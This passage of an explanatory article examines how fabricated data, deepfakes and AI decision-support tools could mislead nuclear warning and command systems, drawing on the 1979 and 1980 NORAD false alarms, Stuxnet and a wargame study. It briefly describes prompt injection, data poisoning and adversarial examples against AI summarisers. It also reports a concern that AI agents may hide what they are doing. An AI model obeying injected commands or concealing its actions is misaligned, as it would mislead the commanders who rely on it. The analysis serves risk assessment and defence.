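# Planted Data, Deepfakes and AI Decision Support in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications

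## How nuclear warning and decision systems work, and where AI enters

Nuclear-armed states use large networks of sensors, computers, communications links and people to watch for attack and direct their nuclear forces. Their militaries are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to the work around those networks, including sorting sensor data, reading intelligence and drawing up options. An adversary may try to tamper with the information before it reaches these tools.

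Suppose that two such states are in a crisis, and a senior commander's staff use an AI tool to summarise the night's reporting. The tool draws on satellite images, intercepted messages, allied reports and video from the open internet. One video shows the other side's defence minister ordering missile units out of their garrisons. A hostile intelligence service faked the video and placed it where the tool would pick it up. If the tool processes it as genuine, the order will appear in the summary as a fact, worded like everything else, and the commander may never see the video. Although no weapon has moved, the commander may now recommend a higher alert or interpret the next ambiguous radar track as the start of an attack.

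The summariser is a decision-support tool, meaning software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. How much harm the fake could do depends on who reads the summary, what other evidence they have and how many minutes they have to check it. Specialists disagree about whether AI makes this a new problem or the familiar risk of hacking and false data in a new place, and the answer depends on how the warning and decision system works.

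### The command system and its five functions

The American system is the best documented, and most public analysis concerns it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Lieutenant General Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, separates two terms that people often merge. Nuclear command and control is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear weapon operations. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that NC3 is made up of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Shanahan writes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 of them.

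US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. Force management covers assigning, training, deploying, maintaining and supplying nuclear forces. Planning means writing and revising the plans for their use. Situation monitoring means collecting, assessing and circulating information about forces, possible targets and events around the world. Decision-making covers the assessment, review and consultation that go into a choice to use nuclear weapons. Force direction carries out that choice and includes orders to launch, to stop an operation or to disable a weapon. The fake video would enter through situation monitoring and reach decision-making from there. Planning is a slower route, because planners who work for months from a false picture of an adversary's forces will build the error into the options a president later sees.

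NC3 has no clear boundary. Most of its systems serve conventional as well as nuclear missions, as Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Specialists call this overlap entanglement. The output of sensors, intelligence tools and conventional military networks outside NC3 can also shape a nuclear decision. The literature calls these adjacent systems, and the summariser in the example would most likely be one of them.

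### From a launch to the president

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces, set out its warning procedures in a 2011 instruction. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a redacted copy that the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. STRATCOM divides warning into three tasks. Detection is picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination is establishing whether the event threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification is passing the result to command centres. STRATCOM accepts that operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but never bring it to zero. Hayes cautions that a later instruction may have replaced this one, though he expects the basic design to have lasted.

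Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). A missile launched from a submarine can arrive much sooner.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs how the United States would spend the 30 minutes after a Russian launch. Blair had been a missile launch officer and spent decades studying nuclear command.

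| Minutes after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missile's exhaust and send the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Teams report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and bring advisers into a conference |
| 9 to 10 | STRATCOM's commander briefs the president on the threat and the response options, and recommends one |
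| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity with a code; the Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20 to 27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire the land-based missiles |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has about seven minutes to think. Up to eleven senior advisers and commanders may be on the line, but Blair notes that some fail to join in time and the others only listen unless the president asks for their views. The warning can also arrive outside the formal route, since a STRATCOM commander on good terms with the president might first call the president directly, even on a mobile phone.

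The teams that assess the data belong mainly to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly. Its commander judges whether an attack on North America is under way. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of conference through which officers passed a warning upward in 1980. Duty officers held a missile display conference to look at anything odd. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 on detections that might have threatened North America. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Officers had called four of these in 1979 and 1980. The causes were a decaying rocket body in low orbit, simulated attack data that someone had loaded into NORAD's computers by mistake, a Soviet training launch with an unusual track, and a faulty chip. The top level, a missile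 attack conference, would have included the president, and nobody had ever convened one. People were involved at every level of the system in those years, and few warnings went past the first.

The warning system's main technical check is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles must confirm a missile warning, because they make different mistakes. Sunlight on high cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared satellite, but it gives no radar echo moving along a ballistic path. An error or deception has to appear consistently in the data from both kinds of sensor to pass for an attack.

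Accounts differ on when the rule applies. Saltini and colleagues write that the US system triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. In Blair's timeline, however, officers notify the president on satellite data from minute four, and the radars report no earlier than minute ten. The accounts are consistent if "alert" means a confirmed attack. Officers begin consulting on data from one sensor, as the hundreds of conferences in 1979 also suggest, and the second sensor confirms or contradicts the first while the president is already weighing a response. The rule therefore protects the final judgement better than the first impression. It also applies to missiles in flight, and radar cannot be used to check a video of a defence minister.

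Warning standards are looser for shorter-range missiles in a regional war. Because these missiles arrive so fast, commanders there have adopted what STRATCOM calls "assured" warning, accepting more false reports in order to get them quickly. Hayes points out that the regional and strategic systems share satellites and some ground stations, so a fault or misreading in one could affect the other.

The time pressure comes largely from launch on warning, the policy option of launching missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. The option is attractive because land-based missiles in known silos can escape destruction only if they launch before the incoming warheads arrive. The first early-warning radars gave about fifteen minutes' notice, which made the option barely feasible, and satellites made it more robust in the early 1970s, according to the National Security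 Archive, a research centre that publishes declassified records. Its collection on launch on warning (2019) traces how the Carter and Reagan administrations then wrote the option into US war plans. According to an article in War on the Rocks, planners calculate that a launch sequence takes at least five minutes, which leaves 25 to detect and assess the attack, reach the president and decide. A president is free to wait. In Blair's timeline, the submarines fire at minute 35 at the earliest, after the first warheads have landed.

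STRATCOM's instruction also covers strategic warning, its term for a notice that an enemy may be about to start hostilities. Such a notice can come hours, days or longer beforehand, and STRATCOM expects it to come from intelligence sources. Analysts piece together images, intercepts and reports, rather than comparing a heat signature with a radar track. Militaries now want AI for this kind of work.

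### Four kinds of software

"AI" in this debate covers at least four sorts of software, and they differ in how they work and in how they go wrong.

Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, so the same input always gives the same output. It is an old technology and is already in use. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile-warning computers use it to identify a launch and its trajectory before operators check the result. They add that security planners have long preferred systems whose reasoning they can inspect and predict. Saltini and colleagues list further automation of this general type. In force management, software tracks the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone having to poll the units. In force direction, it composes the coded launch message after a human has decided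 to launch.

Engineers build a trained classifier, by contrast, from many labelled examples, such as radar returns from warheads and from decoys. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it sorts the examples correctly, and the model then sorts new cases by the same learned pattern. This suits situation monitoring, where a classifier might search satellite images for mobile missile launchers, and force management, where it might predict which piece of equipment will fail next. The learned pattern is spread over many numbers, so engineers cannot read it as they would a written rule.

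A language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. It can summarise, translate and answer questions, often using relevant documents that other software has fetched. It could naturally be used in situation monitoring, to condense thousands of reports, and in planning, to draft and compare courses of action. It could also support the consultation that is part of decision-making, for instance by answering a commander's questions about the options. The model receives both its instructions and its source material as text, which matters for one of the attacks described below.

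An AI agent is an AI system, today usually a language model with access to other programs, that carries out a task in several steps with little human direction. An agent could link monitoring to planning by taking in a new report, querying three databases, revising a list of targets and drafting new options. The US military is already pursuing conventional versions. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker 2026, Defense One) describes one. Agents have the least scope in force direction, because nuclear-armed governments have pledged to keep humans in control of any decision to use the weapons. Even there, Saltini and colleagues see a role for AI in routing messages through a damaged network.

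The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* lists early-warning sensors and decision-support tools as the likely first uses of AI. These serve two of the five functions, situation monitoring and the preparation for decision-making, and the fake video would pass through the same two.

### Four forms of deception

The broad term for the threat is false-data injection, which means placing fabricated or altered information where a system or person will treat it as real. Four techniques recur in the literature.

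A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. It can deceive a person directly, or software can process it first, as in the opening example.

Data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from or the stored material it later consults. An adversary might do this long before a crisis, and the effect might stay hidden until someone asks the relevant question.

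An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misread it. For instance, markings on a missile launcher might lead an image classifier to label it a civilian lorry, while a human analyst would still recognise the launcher in the same picture.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides a command in a document, web page or image that a language model will process. The model treats the command as an instruction rather than as data, so a summariser might leave out a report that it should have included.

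Rule-based software has no training data to poison and does not follow instructions written in ordinary language, but it will still process false input as if it were real. The simulated attack that reached NORAD's computers in November 1979 involved no AI and no intent to deceive.

### What militaries have adopted

The best-known American example is Pathfinder, a NORAD system that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. The data used to stay in separate systems, so no one at NORAD could see the whole. Mishra and Reiner list Pathfinder among the uses of machine learning in NC3 and report that operators now assess threats faster. Their evidence is a trade-press article from March 2021, now more than five years old, and it does not establish how much Pathfinder's output is used in the formal assessment of a nuclear attack.

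Experts disagree about whether nuclear states are integrating AI into NC3. In September 2025 Shanahan saw "no evidence" that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had judged it highly likely that integration was already under way. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since NC3 has used AI for decades if rule-based warning software counts. It is also partly substantive, and on the substance neither side has a strong case. General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, had told Congress in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate" human decision-making, and had called it central to modernising NC3. Shanahan quotes from the same testimony. His statement holds only if "directly" is read narrowly, and he himself expects AI to enter NC3 systems over the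 next decade.

Saltini and colleagues rely on agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let US nuclear weapons laboratories test their language models. Those agreements show official interest in what the models can do with nuclear subjects, but they are not evidence that a model handles warning data.

Official language has changed since then. The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI. In March 2026, Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, told a House subcommittee in a written statement that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and are used to analyze and interpret "vast data streams" (quoted in Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). But STRATCOM does much more than run the launch system, and Correll's statement would be true even if the command used AI only on intelligence and logistics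 data.

In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though work continued on some, such as AI for the cybersecurity of NC3. The department was focusing on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran. This offers only limited reassurance about planted data, because the fabricated video in the opening example would enter through an intelligence tool, and intelligence is where adoption is fastest.

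One project of September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, comes close to the boundary. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, called for proposals for software to fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into a running account of space and missile threats. Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The alerts, each with a confidence score, may go to an analyst, to a person supervising an automated process, or into a fully automated process. Bidders must also supply provenance, a checkable record of where each piece of data came from and what happened to it afterwards, so the buyers are evidently considering whether the inputs are reliable.

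The call does not mention NC3. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), published in Defense News, describes it as a missile-defence project, at a time when interceptors are scarce and operators must decide quickly where to use them. But several of the big American warning radars already serve both missile defence and nuclear attack warning, so a tool bought for one purpose could in time inform the other. So far the call is only a request to industry, and nobody has fielded anything.

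The public knows far less about other nuclear powers. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's NC3 as vast and decades old, much like the American one, with hundreds of linked nodes under a single decision-maker. China's is simpler, and they argue that China can adopt modern technology faster because it has no Cold War hardware to work around, but they name no AI tool that China has put into the system. The rest of the record is mostly pledges about human control, from Russia in a report of May 2026, from China in a joint position with the United States in November 2024, and from Britain and France in a joint paper with the United States in 2022. Shanahan observes that the 2022 paper does not mention AI.

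Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about even the American system. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that much of NC3 is classified and that they inferred what several subsystems do from open sources. For example, they expect AI in the next version of a US Navy data link, although its manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI in describing it. Hayes supposes that AI applications "no doubt" supplement the warning system today, but the instruction he analyses dates from 2011, and censors removed its measures of how well the system performs. Outsiders can establish that STRATCOM wants AI and uses it to analyse data, but not which models, if any, process information between a sensor and the officer who calls the president.

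## The view that this is existing cyber risk in a new place

On one view, the fake video in the commander's summary is a familiar cyber risk. Adversaries could put false information into military computers long before those computers ran AI, and the people who protect nuclear systems have spent decades trying to stop them. AI gives an attacker one more place to plant false information and perhaps an easier way to do it. Defenders still have to control what reaches their systems and check important outputs against an independent source.

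### The argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher on technology and national security, describes machine learning as "still a way of programming computers". Trained models and rule-based software run on the same kind of computer, whose basic design has changed little since the Second World War. The rule of "garbage in, garbage out" therefore still applies, but Lin adds that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some ground truth to test it against.

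Avin and Amadae (2019) address deliberate attack more directly in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, a chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They consider both the AI that a state installs in its own nuclear and intelligence systems and the AI that an adversary might use against them. They conclude that both "expand and amplify existing threats" rather than create new categories of threat. An attacker has always had to find out what equipment the other side runs, look for flaws in it and gain access. Machine learning can make this work faster, cheaper and harder to trace.

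The argument, with its gaps filled in, runs as follows:

1. An AI tool is software, and like other software it tends to give false outputs when it receives false inputs.
2. Adversaries had ways to get false inputs into nuclear and related systems before those systems used modern AI.
3. AI makes some of these attacks cheaper or larger, but they come by the same routes, and the same defences work against them.
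4. Planted data in AI tools is therefore an existing cyber risk, and states can manage it mainly with the security measures and warning checks they already have.

Neither work goes as far as the argument's conclusion. Lin discusses bad data in general, not data planted by an adversary. Avin and Amadae advise states to keep machine learning out of nuclear command and warning systems, which suggests that existing defences are not enough. The first two premises have strong support, and most of the disagreement is about the third.

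### How false data got in before AI

An adversary can deceive a sensor without touching a computer. In July 1943, British bombers over Hamburg dropped strips of foil that filled German radar screens with false echoes, and missile designers have since built decoys that resemble warheads. In such cases the radar correctly detects what is in front of it, but the operator draws the wrong conclusion. Dual phenomenology is one defence against such deception.

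Suppliers offer a second way in. Avin and Amadae imagine a state that sets out to supply components for its adversary's military systems. They cite a 2018 Bloomberg report that Chinese agents had hidden tiny chips on server circuit boards, but this is a weak example because the companies involved denied it and nobody has publicly produced a chip. The SolarWinds breach, which came to light in 2020, is a better one. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update to the American company's network software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. They included the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, although the Energy Department said that the code had reached only its business networks. The intruders were there to spy, but an intruder who can read files can often change them too.

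People with legitimate access are another weak point, and Avin and Amadae include the civilian contractors who build and maintain the systems as well as the military staff who run them. If two people must act together to arm a weapon, an attacker has to compromise two insiders instead of one, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. Maintenance and testing are especially hard to guard because the people who do this work need to load software and data that the computer will accept as genuine.

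The remaining route is through conventional systems entangled with NC3, such as satellites, intelligence tools and logistics networks. Officials often do not class these systems as nuclear, so they receive less security scrutiny. An attacker who may not know about a system's nuclear role could tamper with it, believing the risk of escalation is low, while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear forces. Avin and Amadae extended this concern to the networks that carry news to civilian officials. The fake video would travel through these networks, so the weakness it exploits was documented years before anyone proposed giving a commander a language model.

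Attacking the core of the system is still hard. Lindsay, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, judges that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to attack NC3 by cyber means, but that the difficulty of gaining remote access and covert control "cannot be overstated". Avin and Amadae also concede that it is hard to chart a path from one compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. An adversary who only wants a false report to reach an adviser needs to achieve much less.

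### Isolated networks and Stuxnet

Engineers often protect sensitive computers by air-gapping them, which means keeping them physically disconnected from outside networks. The best-known test of this defence is Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither country has acknowledged it.

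The computers that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz had no internet connection. Stuxnet most likely reached them on a removable drive or on equipment that a contractor brought in. It then interfered with the centrifuges, which kept breaking, while showing the operators readings from normal operation. This made it a false-data attack as well as sabotage.

Isolation still made the attack on Natanz much harder. The attackers could not reliably steer the code from outside, so they had to write it in advance to identify its target and operate without further instructions, which required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Few organisations could have managed it. But isolation did not protect against what trusted people carried into the plant, and the operators' confidence in a closed network may have made them more likely to accept the false readings. Natanz was an industrial plant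 with no part in nuclear warning, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done the same to a warning system.

Isolation has a further limit for AI tools. A centrifuge controller can work without outside information, but a tool that summarises the night's reporting needs it constantly. An air gap would keep out a remote intruder, but staff would still have to transfer the day's video and documents across it, including any fakes. Avin and Amadae make a related point about autonomous systems in general. Security engineers like to restrict a system's functions and inputs, but autonomy needs many of both, so some standard protections may be unworkable. This counts against the third premise, since nominally identical defences may protect AI tools less well.

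### From analogue to digital

American officials worried about hackers in nuclear systems more than forty years ago. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) traces the concern to the film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a nuclear command computer. Ronald Reagan saw it in 1983 and ordered a review, and the directive that followed in 1984 warned that "the technology to exploit these electronic systems is widespread". The United States nevertheless kept adding digital technology. A modernisation programme that began in 2017 devoted more than $77 billion to replacing old analogue equipment in NC3.

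In *On the Precipice*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in January 2026, Hays (2026) finds that many NC3 components used analogue technology and are only now moving to digital designs. (Peter Hays is a space-policy specialist, not the Hayes who analysed STRATCOM's warning instruction.) The new equipment should be faster, more resilient and better able to exchange data between systems. It also brings vulnerabilities in cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum, and a need for secure networks and supply chains, which Hays describes as problems that were "different or not present" in the older systems.

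This partly supports the continuity view, because much of the new exposure comes from digital equipment in general and would exist without any AI models. A fake report can pass through a digital message system with or without a language model at the end of it. But Hays also makes the view less reassuring. If parts of NC3 had little cyber risk while they were analogue, the risk is new to their operators, who may have less practice in handling it than the long history of hacking suggests.

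Avin and Amadae cite a 2018 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, as finding that the Pentagon was only beginning to grasp how vulnerable its weapon systems were to cyberattack. The audit dealt with weapon systems broadly, which include networked components that nuclear forces need. It shows that the military systems surrounding NC3 had serious weaknesses, but not how secure the core of NC3 was then or is now.

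Network design also affects the risk. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026), Schneider argues that highly centralised information-processing nodes make a network efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. A tool that merges hundreds of feeds into one picture could become such a node, and it would be an attractive target whether it used machine learning or hand-written rules.

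### November 1979

NORAD's warning computers were already digital in the 1970s, so there is a record of what happened when false data got into them. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) reports that on 9 November 1979 staff inadvertently fed data from a test scenario into the live warning computers. At the time, NORAD was developing and testing new software on the same system that watched for missiles. The records differ slightly from the popular account, repeated in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), that a technician put a training tape into the wrong machine.

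The National Security Archive, in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), calls the story of the wrong tape a distortion. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test, and its output "was inexplicably transferred" to the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. A rule against loading the wrong tape would not have fixed the system, because test data could reach live displays by a path that its engineers did not understand.

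A full-scale Soviet attack appeared on operators' displays at NORAD in Colorado, at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon's main and alternate command centres. Since the displays agreed, the warning did not look like a local fault. At least ten fighters took off, missile crews went to a higher alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president.

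How far up the warning went is less certain. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with a report of 250 missiles and then one of 2,200. In Gates's telling, Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide rang again to cancel the alarm. The story is poor evidence of how close the false report came to a presidential decision, because it is second-hand and its numbers do not match the 1,400 missiles that a later National Security Archive collection gives for the warning screens.

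Staff at the warning centre caught the error by checking directly with the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack, instead of relying on the contaminated computer. Wright adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so officers had doubts from the start. They would have had less reason for doubt a few months later, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, or in 1983, when a Soviet satellite gave a false alarm at a much tenser time. Wright also points out that an unrelated missile launch at the same time, or a failure in the communication lines, would have made the 1979 warning much harder to dismiss.

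NORAD fixed the problem with ordinary engineering, building a separate $16 million site for developing and testing software so that simulated attacks no longer ran on the live system. The incident is good evidence for the continuity view. Realistic false data entered a critical computer and appeared at every command post. People dealt with the danger by checking an independent source and later by separating test systems from live ones, and either measure would help protect an AI tool today.

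### June 1980

The false data of June 1980 had a different origin and was much less convincing. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to confirm that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June a faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with 2s at random. The chip was in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages, so the error entered after the analysis, which was sound.

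At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch and no way to see what their own equipment was sending. SAC ordered its alert crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones.

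Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, for three reasons. The sensors had detected nothing, which SAC and the Pentagon could tell for themselves because they received satellite data and some radar data directly as well as through NORAD. The numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce. The command posts were also seeing different data. Even so, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

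Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed the 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Brown also told Carter to expect another false alert some day from an unrelated malfunction.

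NORAD changed the filler message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning. It added software to check that outgoing messages matched the data they were based on, and a display that let its staff see what they were sending. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers and tankers at any indication of attack. Under the new orders, the officer would in most conditions first compare NORAD's report with data received directly from the sensors.

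Hays links the Pentagon's guidance on using two independent sources to the alarms of 1979 and 1980. But Hart and Goldwater wrote in October 1980 that this practice, known as dual phenomenology, had been a fundamental feature of the system "for many years". Most likely, the design came first and the alarms led officials to put more weight on it. In June 1980 both kinds of sensor were working properly and neither detected an attack, but SAC had no instruction to check them before it acted.

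Official judgements of the danger also differ. The senators denied that the United States had been close to nuclear war and said the human part of the system had worked. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, since starting a bomber's engines is far short of ordering an attack, but GAO was less satisfied than the senators and also found that false events "have not stopped". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals for faults in the design of the command system. His criticism also applies to the continuity view. People can catch false data in a nuclear warning system, but the same system let it through twice in seven months.

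### Would states attack an opponent's NC3?

The false alarms were accidents, so they don't show whether leaders in a crisis would deliberately attack a rival's nuclear command system. There is no historical record to settle that question. Schneider and colleagues studied it with a wargame that 580 people played in 115 teams, at locations including the US Naval War College, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories, and in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American. Most had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only about one in six claimed nuclear expertise.

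Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt and seized a border region. In the second, it invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first. The teams wrote a response plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen actions, and then answered a survey about their reasons. They did not play against a live opponent.

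The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber exploit, a way into the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some had a vulnerability, meaning they learned that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own NC3. Others had both or neither. The results for the second scenario were as follows.

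| Team's condition | Used the exploit against the neighbour's NC3 | Chose a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | Had none | 0% |

In two of the four conditions, 11 and 21 percent of teams included a nuclear attack in their plan for the second scenario. Across all teams the share was 9 percent, and no team planned a nuclear attack in the first scenario. None of these figures estimates the chance of nuclear war in a real crisis. The groups were also small. If the four conditions had roughly equal numbers of teams, 21 percent is about six teams and 11 percent about three, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

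The finding about the exploit itself is stronger. In the first scenario, 45 percent of the exploit-only teams used the exploit. In the second, a little over 30 percent of the teams that had no exploit still included one in their plans. Many players regarded a cyberattack on nuclear command as covert and less provocative than an air strike, and many combined it with plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces by other means. Teams that knew of a vulnerability mostly became more cautious about using nuclear weapons, but some responded by giving junior commanders authority to launch or by planning to automate the launch decision.

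The game supports the continuity view on motive, because players who had not been offered AI were still eager to interfere with an opponent's NC3. It provides little evidence about planted data, as the exploit blocked launches and did not change what the other side's leaders believed. The researchers also made the exploit stronger than they thought realistic, to test a worst case. Planted data would be a less certain weapon, since the government using it could not know whether a rival would believe the data or how the rival would act on it.

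### Getting in and being believed

The continuity view is stronger on how false data gets into a system than on what happens afterwards. In 1979 and 1980, false data did get in, and the outcome depended on how soon people stopped believing it.

In June 1980 the officers were suspicious because the numbers kept jumping and the command posts disagreed. A tool that condensed several feeds into one clear account could remove those signs, unless its designers made it report contradictions. The data of November 1979 had no such inconsistencies, and Lin thinks that an AI system combining all the early-warning data "would almost certainly" have taken it for a real attack. A realistic simulation includes everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so only someone with access to other information would have grounds for doubt. Lin's prediction therefore depends on which data the system receives.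 A system that received only NORAD's processed data could not have noticed the error, but one with its own links to the radar sites could have found the mismatch that the staff found.

A defender of the view can answer that this is a design problem with a known solution, which is to keep the original feeds separate and require someone to compare them, as SAC did after June 1980. That is a good answer for missile warning, but it is less helpful for the fake video, which radar cannot check and which may deceive a model without any break-in.

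Deception without a break-in is not new, as the foil over Hamburg shows. But a person was reading the German radar screens, and AI tools now interpret some of the data before a person sees it. Avin and Amadae expect AI to make some previously infeasible attacks feasible. They call adversarial examples "a new kind of vulnerability" in the same chapter in which they deny that AI creates new categories of threat. Those two statements can both be true if "category" means the route and the attacker's purpose, but a defender also needs to know how often the attack will work. If an AI tool accepts fabrications that an analyst would have questioned, or if commanders trust its summary more than they would have trusted the underlying reports, defences built around the old routes will stop fewer attacks. In that case the third premise fails, even though every route is familiar.

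## The view that AI agents create a new kind of vulnerability

Several specialists accept that false data has a long history in nuclear warning but still think AI changes the problem. They think part of the danger comes from how trained models and agents work, so a state's leaders could get a false picture even if no intruder entered its networks. Those who have made this case most directly are Shanahan, Isabelle Williams of the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), and Philip Reiner, head of the Institute for Security and Technology.

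### Three versions of the argument

In *AI's Implications for Nuclear Weapons Systems*, a five-minute talk ahead of an April 2025 workshop, Reiner said that modernising NC3 with new digital equipment gives attackers more places to break in, and that advanced AI adds weaknesses that older software lacks. For example, agents seem increasingly able to hide what they are doing, and several agents working together may fail to coordinate or may pursue conflicting goals. Reiner called these questions less well understood and gave no cases. He also judged that AI was, for the moment, helping cyber defenders more than attackers, except in areas such as phishing and deepfakes, which both depend on deceiving someone.

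Shanahan describes four problems that make one another worse:

- **Cascading errors.** When one model's output becomes another's input, a mistake or a manipulation can spread, and linked models may behave in ways that nobody programmed. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes it less likely that anyone will stop the error.
- **Adjacent systems.** AI in conventional sensors, networks and intelligence tools can shape a nuclear decision without the decision-makers knowing it.
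- **Language models.** Shanahan considers them too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Staff may still use them for other work that later finds its way into nuclear planning.
- **Agents.** They can act across several networks on their own initiative. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on them will be much harder than giving them tasks.

In September 2025, Shanahan described military agents as highly likely but still to come. The Pentagon launched one such project, Agent Network, the following June. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). The Taiwanese news report *美國防部發布「代理人網絡」強化戰場情報分析* (林, 2026) says that the Pentagon is working on the project with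 its Indo-Pacific, European and Southern commands, and that the Pentagon says the system will not select or attack targets by itself. Agent Network is a tool for battle management and targeting, which would make it an adjacent system.

In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Williams names three assumptions that may have guided governments' earlier safety and security reviews of their nuclear systems: that the systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. She argues that AI may undermine all three. The people who build advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models. Keeping a human in charge is also a weaker safeguard if that person depends on AI-written assessments, or has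 too little time to do otherwise.

This view allows that some AI risks are not new. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for an earlier NTI study, *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, and concluded that AI and other new technologies speed up known nuclear risks and also create new types, including insecure AI and data. The first finding is close to the continuity view, so the dispute is over how much of the risk is new.

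### An agent writes an assessment

Suppose the commander's staff in the opening example use an agent instead of a summariser. The fake video of the defence minister is already online when, at midnight, they ask the agent whether the other side is preparing its missile forces for use. They want a two-page answer by six in the morning.

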